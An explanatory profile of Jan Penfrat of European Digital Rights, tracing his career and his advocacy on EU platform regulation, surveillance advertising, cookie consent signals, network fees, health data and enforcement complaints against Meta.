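# Jan Penfrat: career and digital-rights advocacy at European Digital Rights in Brussels

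## Who is Jan Penfrat, and how did he come to European Digital Rights?

Jan Penfrat works in Brussels as Senior Policy Advisor for European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of about 50 civil society organisations that defend human rights in the digital world. He leads EDRi's work on platform regulation, the European Union's rules for social networks, search engines, app stores and other online services. His job is to persuade the politicians and officials who write and enforce those rules to protect users. Before EDRi hired him in February 2019, he had worked for a commercial lobbying firm, reported on technology for a German magazine and taught people how to protect their data online.

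*Our Team*, EDRi's online staff page, lists two EU laws of 2022 among Penfrat's files. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle content, advertising, recommendations and risks to users. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms may use their market power. He also covers disinformation and surveillance advertising, which targets individuals using personal data about their behaviour. A third law, the AI Act of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and for general-purpose models. Penfrat speaks publicly about AI, but his colleague Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun is responsible for the subject at EDRi.

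### The organisation he works for

Penfrat uses the term "digital rights" to mean human rights in a digital environment. In *#7 Jan Penfrat (EDRi)*, a 2025 podcast interview by the web browser company Vivaldi, he gave privacy, free expression, access to information and freedom of assembly as the traditional examples. He singled out private communication because other rights depend on it. For example, people who cannot discuss a demonstration in private will struggle to organise one. He said EDRi now also has to deal with health policy, the car industry and financial services, since all of these are going digital.

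Penfrat put EDRi's membership at 50 organisations in that interview. The exact count in EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) is 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. The members include the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, the Austrian privacy group noyb, Poland's Panoptykon Foundation, Wikimedia Deutschland and the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation. Affiliates can become full members, as Germany's SUPERRR Lab and Croatia's GONG did in 2025. The members meet once a year in a General Assembly, which adopted a strategy for 2025 to 2030 in Paris in May 2025. The Assembly also appointed the current executive director, Amber Sinha, who had earlier run the Centre for Internet and Society in India and took up the post in December 2025.

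Penfrat acknowledged to Vivaldi that groups this varied do not always agree, but he called this a strength because looking at a problem from many angles makes them less likely to miss something. Many members specialise in one or two issues. The Brussels office tries to cover the whole range and, by his account, sometimes struggles to do so.

The office exists mainly to deal with the EU institutions, and its work follows their lawmaking process. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend the proposal and must adopt the same text before it takes effect. An advocate can answer the Commission's consultations before a proposal appears, suggest amendments to members of Parliament, or ask a group in a national capital to approach its government before the Council settles its position.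 The three institutions usually negotiate the final text, which gives outsiders a last chance to argue for changes. The work continues after adoption because the Commission may still have to write guidelines and is the main enforcer of the DSA and the DMA.

EDRi divides the labour accordingly. The Brussels office leads coordination and advocacy at EU level, while member organisations lead most lawsuits and the campaigns in their own countries. The office's work on age verification in 2025 was typical of its routine work. It compiled members' objections into detailed written feedback on the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 28 of the DSA, which concerns the protection of minors, and raised them directly with members of Parliament. Other work is more visible, such as the two-day meeting EDRi hosted in October 2025 for more than 100 delegates from groups opposed to the EU's deregulation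 plans. The coalition behind that meeting ran a billboard campaign across Brussels on 19 November, when the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, its package of amendments to EU data and AI laws.

EDRi does all this with a small staff. Penfrat told Vivaldi that the office had 18 people, seven of them on policy and advocacy, and a budget of "2 million and a bit". By the end of 2025 it had 19 full-time employees and one part-time, and the April 2026 staff list still has seven people in policy posts, including Penfrat. In 2025 EDRi had an income of €2,467,057 and spent €2,387,627. Advocacy took the largest share of spending, €670,410 or about 28%, followed closely by network development and campaigns. EDRi also passed on more than €200,000 to member organisations and close partners, up from €85,300 the year before. Over €100,000 of that went to eight members for work on holding platforms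 to account, the field that Penfrat leads in Brussels.

Foundations supplied 72% of EDRi's income, including the Network of European Foundations, Stiftung Mercator, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. Membership and observer fees brought in about 5%, and individual donors 2%. Companies gave 17%, and one of them, Vodafone Germany, was the largest single donor of the year, with €250,000. Mozilla gave about €109,000 and DuckDuckGo about €43,000. Mozilla's browser and DuckDuckGo's search engine compete with Google's, so part of EDRi's money comes from firms that may gain when the EU restrains a larger rival. None of the five companies usually called Big Tech (Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft) appears among the donors for 2025. Penfrat said in the interview that each of them has far more to spend than EDRi does.

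### From EUTOP to EDRi

Penfrat's route into this work began at a commercial lobbying firm. The public record of his background is thin. It consists mostly of short biographies that repeat one another's phrases, so their agreement adds little to what EDRi wrote when it hired him. They omit what he studied and when, the dates of every job before 2019, and his consulting clients. It is unclear whether his journalism came before his training work or alongside it.

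Penfrat holds two master's degrees, one from Freiburg University in Germany and one from the College of Europe in Belgium, a postgraduate institute for European studies whose graduates have long gone on to work in and around the EU institutions. He then started his career as a policy consultant at EUTOP, according to EDRi's notice introducing him. The notice also gives his earlier surname, Weisensee, which is useful for finding his older work.

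EUTOP's entry in Best in Brussels' directory *Leading Mid-to-Large Consultancies* (2026) says the firm has operated since 1990 and has had a Brussels office since 1991. In the entry, EUTOP calls itself a "structural process partner" for companies and associations, meaning that it advises clients on how a decision moves through the institutions and how to present their case along the way. An undated biography of Penfrat, the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, mentions "a Brussels-based lobbying firm" without naming it. That description fits EUTOP's Brussels office, though the firm's head office is in Munich.

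LobbyFacts' *EUTOP Europe GmbH* (2025) draws on the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their clients and spending. It lists EUTOP's lobbying costs for 2023 as €5,650,000, more than twice EDRi's income two years later. The firm declared 42 people involved in lobbying, many of them part-time, equal to just under 20 full-time posts. Its largest clients were BMW and British American Tobacco, each in the €700,000 to €799,999 band. The publisher Burda and the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 hired it to work on the DSA and the DMA, and Deutsche Telekom hired it for a long list of issues that included both laws, AI and data protection. EUTOP supplied this information itself, and Penfrat told Vivaldi that hardly anyone verifies what lobbyists enter in the register.

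Penfrat had been at EDRi for four years by 2023, so the client list shows what kind of firm EUTOP is, but not which clients he worked for. LobbyFacts also lists the people who have held European Parliament passes for EUTOP since January 2017. Neither Penfrat nor Weisensee is among them, but many of the firm's lobbyists have no pass, so this doesn't show when Penfrat left.

After EUTOP, he became a freelance reporter for Golem.de, a German online magazine about information technology. He covered internet regulation, IT security and open source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. re:publica's *Jan Penfrat* (2019), the biography for his appearance at the digital-society conference in Berlin, lists the same three subjects. No biography cites a particular article. Any articles that survive in the magazine's archive may carry the name Weisensee, which he was still using in 2016.

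He also worked as an independent IT security trainer and co-founded the Privacy Training Center, a Belgian non-profit in the same field. In *Privacy Training Center empowers you to protect your online freedom*, a September post on EDRi's blog, Weisensee (2016) described it as a new organisation run by "IT consultants, programmers, privacy researchers and policy geeks". The center held regular workshops in Brussels on privacy and data protection. Beginners learned what social media apps do with their data, and small organisations could get help introducing encrypted e-mail. Other courses covered secure file sharing, encrypted calls, anonymity and protection against web tracking. The trainers recommended free software wherever they could.

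The post compares the workshops to crypto parties, but describes them as more structured and better tailored to the audience. *Cryptoparties* (Monsees, 2020) describes a global movement of gatherings, unrelated to cryptocurrency, where citizens learn to improve their digital privacy and security. The Center aimed first at non-profits, journalists and ordinary citizens, but it also designed staff training for businesses, reasoning that secure software helps little if employees post sensitive material on Facebook.

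The Center also connects Penfrat with EDRi well before 2019. It grew out of two "Privacy Cafés" held in the European Parliament in 2015 with EDRi and Access Now, an international digital-rights group in the EDRi network, and it continued to offer workshops to policymakers from every institution and party. Penfrat had therefore written for EDRi's website and helped to found an organisation that grew out of EDRi events more than two years before he joined EDRi's staff.

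The 2016 curriculum listed intrusive online advertising as a threat, and it later became one of Penfrat's policy files. The workshops taught people to defend themselves one tool at a time, but in the Vivaldi interview nine years later he argued for strong legislation instead. He called it "a bit unfair" to put the burden on individuals, because the advertising system is too opaque for anyone who does not study it and only a minority of people know what an ad blocker is. He did not say when or why he came to that view. The two approaches are compatible, but EDRi employs him to pursue legislation.

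EDRi (2019) announced his appointment on 12 February 2019, with the same title he holds today. He initially covered platform regulation, online disinformation, surveillance, telecommunications and "e-evidence", the EU's term for police and prosecutors' access to electronic data, including data that a company holds in another country. He has kept platform regulation and disinformation, while colleagues now cover some of the other subjects. Chloé Berthélémy leads on law enforcement and cross-border access to data, Aljosa Ajanovic Andelic covers unlawful state surveillance and hacking, and Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal works on commercial surveillance and online tracking, which is close to Penfrat's own work on advertising.

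## Which EU laws has he worked on, and what did he want from them?

EDRi gave Penfrat a broad set of subjects in 2019, but his work soon narrowed to platforms, disinformation and surveillance advertising. By September 2021, EDRi's staff page described his job as it does today, and Berthélémy had taken over cross-border access to data. Sarah Chander led on AI before Tiyavorabun, and Ella Jakubowska led on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. His colleagues have therefore handled AI and state surveillance for at least five years. In 2023 he also signed articles on telecom fees and medical records, which his job description doesn't mention.

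### Surveillance advertising and his alternative

Penfrat has explained his demands most fully on surveillance advertising. Much of it depends on real-time bidding, which Germanwatch's *Potential of Contextual Advertising* (2025) describes as an automated auction that matches profiles of users with adverts. When someone opens a website or app with advertising space to sell, its software sends an exchange a request describing the space and the person. The exchange forwards the request to possible buyers, whose computers check how well the person fits the audience an advertiser wants, and then bid. The highest bidder's advert appears within a fraction of a second.

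Penfrat objects mainly to how the auctions share personal data. In the Vivaldi interview, he called each auction "a massive privacy breach" because dozens or even hundreds of companies, including the losing bidders, receive a person's profile so that they can bid. Much of the data comes from free apps, whose developers build in trackers to help them make money.

His alternative is contextual advertising, which places adverts according to what people are reading and requires no personal data. A company that wants to reach car lovers buys space in a car magazine, and one that wants left-leaning readers picks The Guardian. The publisher can choose the most suitable page. Penfrat accepts that advertising probably has to pay for some free services, including Vivaldi's browser, although he would rather not see adverts himself. But he called it "a lie" that people must choose between surveillance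 advertising and paying for everything.

The industry argues that less targeting means less money. Meta (2025) linked its personalised advertising tools to €213 billion of economic activity and 1.44 million jobs in the EU in 2024, and put advertisers' revenue at €3.98 for every euro they spent. Those figures do not show how much business would disappear without personal data, since companies would still advertise in other ways. Meta's *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) gives more direct evidence, from a version of the company's adverts that uses almost 90% less data. Users closed these adverts as "irrelevant", "repetitive" or the like almost 800% more often. But this is weak evidence about adverts on ordinary websites, because Meta designed that version while arguing against having to offer it, and a social media feed has no single subject to match adverts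 to, as a car magazine does.

Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022) cites revenue increases from contextual adverts of 149% at the Dutch publisher NPO and 391% at a Norwegian news group. These cases show that the switch can raise revenue, but they were chosen for a campaign paper and don't show that a typical publisher would gain. *How "Privacy Capitalism" Is Taking Over European Policy Debates* (2021), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, denies that contextual adverts are a substitute for tracking-based ones and accuses supporters of a ban of having commercial motives. Some supporters do have such motives. The Markup's *Is Momentum Shifting Toward a Ban on Behavioral Advertising* (2022) names DuckDuckGo among the companies that hoped stricter privacy rules would break Google and Meta's hold on online advertising. Those motives are a reason to check the supporters'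 figures, but they don't make Penfrat's description of the auctions wrong.

### The fight over the Digital Services Act

EDRi tried to use the DSA to end surveillance advertising. When the Commission proposed the law in December 2020, Penfrat, in EDRi's *A for effort*, called it "an important step" but said it would not free people from a centralised platform economy. EDRi then supported the Tracking-Free Ads Coalition, in which more than 20 members of the European Parliament and over 50 organisations sought a complete ban on such advertising.

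In January 2022, Parliament rejected an amendment to outlaw targeted advertising but voted overwhelmingly to stop platforms from using sensitive data, such as political views or sexuality, to choose adverts (Fortune, 2022). It also wanted to ban targeted advertising to minors and to give people who refuse tracking a fair way to use a service. Penfrat told The Markup that bringing a ban into the mainstream was "a huge success". In a comment carried by EUbusiness, he said a full ban would have been more effective and called the limits on sensitive data, along with a ban on manipulative design, "the next-best thing".

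He blames a huge counter-campaign for much of the outcome. He told Vivaldi that Big Tech bought full-page adverts in major newspapers across Europe and covered Brussels airport and the city's stations, where politicians would see them. He said EDRi estimated that this cost "tens of millions of euros within a few weeks", but gave no breakdown.

The best available count is much lower but covers much less. In People vs Big Tech's *Facebook Turns to Newspaper Ads in an Attempt to Influence the DSA*, Felix Duffy of the German transparency group LobbyControl estimated that Facebook spent €6.8 million on image advertising in German print media from December 2020 to late September 2021. Only one of the three campaigns, worth €2.5 million between July and September, promoted personalised advertising. The others dealt with the pandemic and the German election. Facebook may have paid less, because Duffy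 used list prices, but the count excludes online adverts, production costs and every other country. Facebook denied that the personalised advertising campaign was related to legislation, but it aimed one Twitter advert at people whose interests resembled those of German ministries' followers.

A Europe-wide total in the tens of millions is therefore possible, but the German figures do not confirm it, especially not over just a few weeks. There is better evidence that a large campaign existed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Corporate lobbying undermined the EU's push to ban surveillance ads* (2022) counted 613 encounters between members of Parliament and lobbyists on the DSA, using incomplete logs. Google had the most, with 23, followed by Facebook with 16. Sources in Parliament told the group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that lobbying was a main reason the ban failed. The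 ban would have faced another obstacle anyway, because national governments wanted only more transparency about targeted adverts.

The final law kept part of what Parliament had asked for. Article 26 bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, and Article 28 bans profiling-based adverts for minors. In EDRi's *EU negotiators approve good DSA, but more work is needed*, Penfrat said the April 2022 compromise would help phase out some of the worst practices but could only be a starting point.

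That November, he and Sebastian Becker Castellaro described the gaps in *The DSA fails to reign in the most harmful digital platform businesses* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The restrictions apply to platforms such as Facebook, but not to the many websites and apps that carry Google's adverts. Platforms may also still target people elsewhere on the web. Advertisers can use a stand-in for sensitive data. For example, a platform that may not target pregnant women could offer a category of people interested in baby toys, as long as the category does not itself reveal a pregnancy. Article 25 bans manipulative design on platforms, but exempts practices already covered by the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They concluded that this leaves out every pop-up asking for consent to collect personal data. They still judged the DSA a step forward, partly because politicians had learned from the debate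 how the advertising business works.

### A signal to replace cookie banners

The pop-ups that the DSA does not regulate are mostly cookie banners. The GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on private communications, require companies to obtain consent before they track people for advertising. Penfrat told Vivaldi that the industry deliberately makes "accept all" the easiest answer. He wants a mandatory automatic signal as "the bare minimum". People would say once whether they accept tracking, and their browser or operating system would send that answer to websites, which would have to respect it without asking again.

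The signal has to be mandatory because the voluntary version failed. According to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026), some browsers introduced a "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years ago, and the advertising industry ignored it. The European Parliament tried to make a similar signal binding in the late 2010s, but industry resistance defeated the attempt. Germany later created a legal framework for consent management services but let trackers ignore their signals.

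In November 2025 the Commission included a binding signal in Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus. It was more cautious than the one Penfrat had described earlier that year. People would set their preferences for each website instead of refusing all tracking at once, and news media could ignore the signal to protect their advertising income. Nineteen civil society organisations, businesses and academics defended the article in noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), which points out that California already requires websites to respect such signals. Domínguez de Olazábal, not Penfrat, spoke for EDRi in that campaign.

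Google, news publishers, broadcasters and advertisers all lobbied against Article 88b, according to Check My Ads (2026), a group that monitors the advertising industry. Lex Zard, who wrote the group's piece, supports the signal but thinks publishers need a way to earn money from people who refuse tracking. Zard therefore wants narrow exemptions from the consent rules for low-risk advertising. Industry representatives reply that adverts safe enough for privacy advocates do not earn enough. Penfrat's argument for contextual advertising depends on such adverts earning enough, and the revenue figures from both sides do not settle whether they do.

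Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the governments' position in the Council, dated 21 October 2026, drops the signal by deleting Article 88b. Websites would no longer need consent for six purposes, including measuring contextual adverts, and would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The signal could still return in negotiations with Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

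### Who should pay for the network?

Telecommunications had been part of Penfrat's original remit, and he returned to it in 2023 to oppose a proposed fee on some of the largest technology companies. For over a decade, large telecom operators had wanted content providers such as Netflix and YouTube to pay what the operators call a "fair share" for the traffic these companies send through their networks. The Commission opened a consultation on the idea in February 2023, arguing that new technology would change the operators' business model and that Europe needed a sustainable way to pay for resilient networks (quoted in EFF, 2023).

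Penfrat's signed article, EDRi's *Commission launches internet fee consultation full of biased questions* (2023), argued that a film on a server creates no traffic until a customer requests it, and that this customer already pays an internet provider to deliver it. With a fee, he argued, operators would be paid twice for one service. He also accused them of inconsistency, because they had earlier encouraged heavy use by not counting some large companies' services towards customers' data limits. Because the networks are private, he wrote, a fee would enrich shareholders. He cited a study of telephone charges that found less advanced infrastructure in countries with higher access fees. If the EU wants more money from large technology companies, he wrote, it should raise corporate tax.

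His point about who requests the traffic rebuts the claim that content providers impose it on the networks, but it does not settle how operators should pay for extra capacity, which was the Commission's concern. The correlation found with telephone charges is only indirect evidence about internet fees.

The dispute put EDRi on the same side as CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, which also opposed the charge in *Network Fees* (2023). Penfrat's stated reason was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and he held to it even when Google stood to benefit. The Internet Society found in the consultation responses that some network operators opposed the fee too. The Commission nevertheless returned to the idea in a 2024 White Paper, which van Schewick (2024), a net neutrality scholar at Stanford, described as the same plan in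 a new costume.

### Medical records without patients' consent

The Commission's May 2022 proposal for a European Health Data Space had two parts. The first would help doctors share records across borders, so that a Swedish doctor could see a patient's scan from Romania. The Commission expected this to reduce unnecessary tests and prescriptions, and promised strict privacy rules, according to IAPP's *EU plans to improve health data access*. The second would require doctors and hospitals to give records to a public authority, which could then give others access for research and product development, including training AI.

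Penfrat and Silke Lüder, deputy chair of a German association of independent doctors, criticised the second part in EUobserver's *EU plans allow Big Tech to exploit your medical records, without permission* (2023). The authority would decide who got access, without needing the patient's permission. They warned that drug companies, app developers and Google could apply, and that medical records are almost impossible to make truly anonymous. They also feared misuse by governments, citing a January 2023 police raid on a gynaecologist's office in Szczecin, Poland, where officers seized records going back to 1996 in an abortion case. Penfrat and Lüder did not object to sharing records for treatment, but they demanded that anyone wanting the data for research first obtain the patient's explicit consent. They cited an Ipsos poll in which 75% of Europeans set the same condition.

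Requiring consent can give researchers a distorted picture of the population, because the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse or never answer. The article does not discuss this problem. An opt-out reduces it by including everyone who does not object, and Techzine's *EU proposal gives medical data to product developers* reports that several medical organisations asked for one.

Lawmakers chose the opt-out, so patients may object to the reuse of their data, a right the original proposal did not give them. The regulation has been in force since March 2025. It does not require researchers to ask patients first, as Penfrat and Lüder had wanted it to. Governments can also override an objection for purposes that SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates corporate power, considers far too loosely defined.

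## What has he done to get these laws enforced, and with whom?

After the DSA and the DMA passed, Penfrat turned to getting companies to comply with them. The Commission enforces the DMA. Under the DSA, it supervises the largest platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) alongside national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. Each coordinator is responsible for the companies established in its country. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán has the largest workload because Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X all have their EU base there.

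Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover under the DSA and 10% under the DMA. In *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), the think tank Centre for Future Generations put Meta's maximum DSA fine at more than €9 billion, based on the company's 2024 revenue.

### The case for an independent agency

Penfrat told Vivaldi that while lawmakers were debating the two laws, EDRi had called for an independent agency to enforce them, so that enforcement would not depend on political will or become part of political bargaining. He said the main reply was that a new agency would take too long to set up and cost too much.

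The reply had some merit, because by early 2024 the Commission had already opened formal DSA investigations into X and TikTok. Penfrat conceded in the interview that its enforcement operation seemed "set up quite nicely", and he called the officials hardworking and well informed. But he did not know whether they had enough people and skills to use their powers to enter companies, question employees and seize documents. He also thought very high fines would need support from the commissioners. Henna Virkkunen had recently replaced Thierry Breton, whom he remembered for "big words and big gestures", as the commissioner responsible.

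He was more worried about Washington. He imagined President Trump threatening to leave NATO if the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X, and admitted that he did not know what he would do as commissioner. An agency would take that decision away from people who also manage relations with the United States, but it could still come under pressure. Formal independence from the ministries did not protect the chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, whom the government replaced with a former head of Amazon UK. Penfrat condemned the replacement in the same interview.

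In *Why Europe's new tech laws have the world on edge*, EDRi later asked for more staff and money for the Commission's enforcement units, and for those units to be free to pursue cases without interference from commissioners or Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. By then, trade negotiations and demands from industry and governments for "simplification" were reshaping enforcement priorities, as the Centre for Future Generations described in its autumn *Enforcement spotlight* (2025).

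### Two articles on resistance and pressure

Penfrat described the companies' resistance in EDRi's *Delay, depress, destroy*, an article dated 7 March 2024, the day the DMA became fully applicable. In the article, which first appeared on euronews, he accused Amazon, Meta and TikTok of using lawsuits to delay the new laws, and Apple of "malicious compliance", which means following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

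Amazon had argued in court that the DSA's strictest duties were meant for companies that earn most of their money from advertising. Penfrat replied that the law explicitly covers online shops too. Meta and TikTok were challenging the annual fee that large platforms pay towards the cost of supervising them. Penfrat counted the fee among the wins of EDRi and other civil society groups. He put the total cost of supervision at about €45 million a year, with €11 million due from Meta and €3.9 million from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

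Penfrat called both sums "way below" the legal limit of 0.05% of annual profit. His own profit figures support this for Meta, whose limit would be about $23.5 million, but not for ByteDance, whose limit would be $1 million based on the $2 billion profit he gave.

He also wrote that some of the lawsuits seemed to have no merit except to delay enforcement. Meta's lawsuits have caused delay, but some have also exposed legal errors. The EU's General Court ruled for Meta and TikTok in September 2025 because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to set its method for calculating the fee, but it dismissed Amazon's case two months later. In June 2026 it also decided that the DMA should not cover Facebook Marketplace, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026).

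The complaint about Apple concerned its plan to let other companies offer app stores and browsers on iPhones, as the DMA requires. Apple would still check every app and charge developers a fee. Apple said its control would keep users safe, while Penfrat cited developers who called the terms "abusive" and "extortion". Those developers had money at stake, but the features they objected to were part of Apple's announced plan.

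Penfrat was more hopeful about the Commission. He praised its 2023 workshops on the DMA for giving civil society a real voice and said that industry lobbyists had not dominated them. But SOMO found that Big Tech companies and the third parties they fund made up a sizeable share of attendees at the workshops it examined, and that they deflected criticism and distorted the debate.

Industry associations had praised both laws in 2022. Penfrat offered an explanation for the change in Observatoire des multinationales' *Inside the far right network targeting Europe's digital rules*. He said that many of the DSA's rules cost the companies little because they already moderated content, and that they decide which laws to support based on what costs them money and what is "politically opportune".

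Politics had become the main concern by the time EDRi published *Meta and X are going rogue* on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. EDRi is the author, with Penfrat named at the foot. In the article, EDRi attacks Meta for loosening its rules on hateful conduct so that users may, for example, call LGBTQ+ people "mentally ill", and accuses Musk of using X for far-right propaganda. EDRi also denies that the DSA is a "censorship tool". It says the law does not ban any kind of political propaganda, but requires platforms to be open and even-handed in applying their own rules.

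EDRi demanded that the EU not slow or pause any investigation under the DSA or the DMA. It said doing so would be "a grave mistake" because giving in would invite more bullying. It also demanded public money for independent alternatives to the big platforms, arguing that even successful enforcement would leave a few companies with too much power.

The article's evidence is uneven. Anyone could check Meta's new rules because the company had published them. The evidence for the suspicion that X secretly promotes Musk's posts is a Commission inquiry and what users "will probably have seen". Penfrat acknowledged to Vivaldi that such manipulation is very hard to prove because outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms.

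### The complaint against Meta's feeds

Three months later, EDRi helped bring a case that did not require access to the algorithms. Facebook and Instagram normally order posts by profiling users, which means predicting from their behaviour what will interest them. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer an alternative without profiling. Meta had introduced chronological feeds in 2023, but users could not make one their default, as Bits of Freedom explained in *We filed a complaint against Meta* (2025).

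Four organisations filed a complaint with Coimisiún na Meán on 15 April 2025, on behalf of an Irish user of both platforms. Besides EDRi, they were the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, the Berlin-based Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), which defends civil liberties in court, and Convocation Research + Design. Their *Complaint against Meta Platforms regarding violation of Art. 38, 27(3), 25* (2025) relies on three articles of the DSA:

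| Provision | What it requires | What the complainants objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 38 | An option without profiling on very large platforms | The option exists but is too hard to reach and keep |
| Article 27(3) | A "directly and easily accessible" way to choose and change the feed | Unclear labels, extra steps and a choice that does not last |
| Article 25 | No design that deceives or manipulates users | The apps return people to the feed they rejected |

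The organisations examined the apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. Reaching Facebook's chronological feed took four steps on a phone and three on a computer, while the profiled feed appeared as soon as the user opened Facebook. On Instagram's mobile app, the switch took two clicks. Both apps went back to the profiled feed when the user restarted them. The complainants said Meta had a commercial motive, because the profiled feed keeps people on the platform longer and so lets Meta show them more adverts.

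The complainants conceded that the DSA does not explicitly require platforms to let users change the default. They argued that this requirement follows from Article 27(3), because the right to "select" an option and "modify" it at any time would be pointless if the app cancelled the user's choice at every restart. Under Article 25, they argued that overriding a choice is worse than repeatedly asking users to reconsider it, which the DSA already treats as a possible manipulative practice.

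As a remedy, they wanted Meta to let users choose a feed without profiling, show it on the main screen and keep it there until users change it. They also asked for clearer names and descriptions, citing LinkedIn and the non-commercial network Mastodon as examples. Because the Commission is solely responsible for Article 38, they suggested that the Irish regulator ask it to examine the matter as well.

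Penfrat's own part is less clear. His name is at the foot of EDRi's announcement, *Civil society files DSA complaint against Meta for toxic, profiling-fueled feeds*, and EDRi's website lists it under his name. This links him to the complaint but doesn't show who drafted it or planned the case.

The first result came from the Netherlands, where Bits of Freedom sued Meta while the Irish regulator was still assessing the complaint, and won in 2025. The court gave Meta until 31 December 2025 to comply. EU DisinfoLab (2025) saw the ruling as proof that private lawsuits can enforce the DSA, but at an immense cost to civil society. An appeal court confirmed in March 2026 that Meta was breaking the law, according to the four organisations' joint statement, *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (EDRi, 2026). Meta then changed its apps for Dutch users only.

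Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations on 5 May 2026, one into Facebook and one into Instagram, under Articles 27(3) and 25(1). It said in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that reviews by its supervision team and "an assessment of complaints" had prompted them, but it did not name the complainants. The four organisations took this as a reference to their complaint. They welcomed the investigations but criticised the regulator for telling them little during the 13-month wait. An Irish decision matters more to them than the Dutch one because it could force Meta to change its apps across the EU.

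Meta denies breaking the DSA. Its spokesperson said the company had announced in 2023 an option without profiling (Echo Live, *Children's Rights Alliance calls on Meta to engage with media watchdog investigation*). That does not answer the complaint, which accepts that the option exists and objects to how Meta presents it.

Meta has also tried to stop the investigations. In July 2026 the Irish High Court allowed it to challenge them, as Echo Live reported in *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*. Meta argues, among other things, that the regulator is investigating the wrong company, because only Meta's Irish subsidiary provides Facebook and Instagram in the EU.

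In November the same court rejected a similar argument from Musk and one of X's parent companies and let the investigation of X proceed, Irish Legal News reported in *High Court*. The judge intended the ruling as a "form of lead judgment" for other cases, The Irish Times reported in *High Court rejects Elon Musk's 'lead' challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). That weakens Meta's position, but no ruling has been reported in its own case.

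### How EDRi builds its coalitions

According to Bruce Lawson, who interviewed Penfrat for Vivaldi, EDRi also coordinated an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking the Commission to enforce the DMA. Lawson praised the letter for presenting the dispute as an assault by Big Tech on everyone, including Americans, rather than as Europe against American technology. Penfrat did not say who had signed the letter or whether he had written it. Lawson had his own interest in the subject, since he also lobbies for Vivaldi, whose browser competes with Google's and Apple's.

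Penfrat said the Brussels office pools members' expertise and takes it into the policy debate. He did not describe a vote or other formal procedure for agreeing on a common position. Members do not have to join every case. Two of the groups behind the Meta complaint, Bits of Freedom and GFF, also joined EDRi and six others in July 2025 in accusing X of using sensitive personal data to target adverts. EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025) credits the research to AI Forensics, one of the nine.

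In early 2024, EDRi and other expert organisations had already given the Commission evidence that LinkedIn might be breaking the same ban on using sensitive data, one of the advertising limits EDRi had fought for.

### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

Penfrat told Vivaldi that fines worth billions should come "very soon", but the first ones were much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, as the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recorded in *Don't let Big Tech rewrite EU law*. The DMA's limit of 10% of revenue would have allowed a fine of more than €15 billion for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue, so its fine was less than 1.5% of the maximum. The Meta case bears directly on Penfrat's demands because it concerned the company requiring users to either accept tracking or pay.

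In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, despite the pressure from Washington that Penfrat had feared. It also held that Musk himself was one of X's providers.

Several more cases against Meta remain open. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the design of Facebook and Instagram breaks the DSA, a finding Meta can contest. The features at issue include infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). Of the Commission's DSA cases against Meta, this one is closest to the feed complaint, since both concern design that keeps people watching. But removing infinite scroll would not by itself let anyone keep a feed without profiling.

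On 1 December, facing a possible fine, Meta promised to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to Kitson (2026: *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*). The feed complaint also rests on the idea that extra steps discourage people from using their rights.

The other findings are further from what Penfrat has asked for. In spring 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta does too little to keep children under 13 off its platforms (Digital Watch, *Ireland and the EU intensify DSA pressure on Meta*). On 3 December it announced a preliminary finding that Meta fails to protect users from millions of fraudulent adverts, which had drawn billions of views (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission says Meta still allows millions of fraudulent adverts*). Stopping those adverts would protect people from scams, but Meta could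 still use personal data to target the rest.

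## What does he say about Big Tech, AI and digital sovereignty?

Penfrat's work on individual laws is part of a broader argument that the largest technology companies have too much political power, and that fining them for particular breaches does not take it away. He explained this most fully in the 2025 interview with Vivaldi, saying that EDRi worries about monopolies but also about "societal power, political power" that companies can use to gain further advantages.

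### Why size matters

Penfrat thinks large companies gain influence in two ways. A company with 3 billion people on its platform can show them some information and withhold the rest, which gives it power over opinion. A large company also accumulates cash, which it spends on lobbying.

EDRi argued that countries should not leave public debate and election campaigns to "a small caste of billionaires", who might not have abused their position yet but could do so at any time. Penfrat said this danger had long seemed somewhat theoretical to Europeans. In his view, Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, now X, and the behaviour of technology executives after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 made it real.

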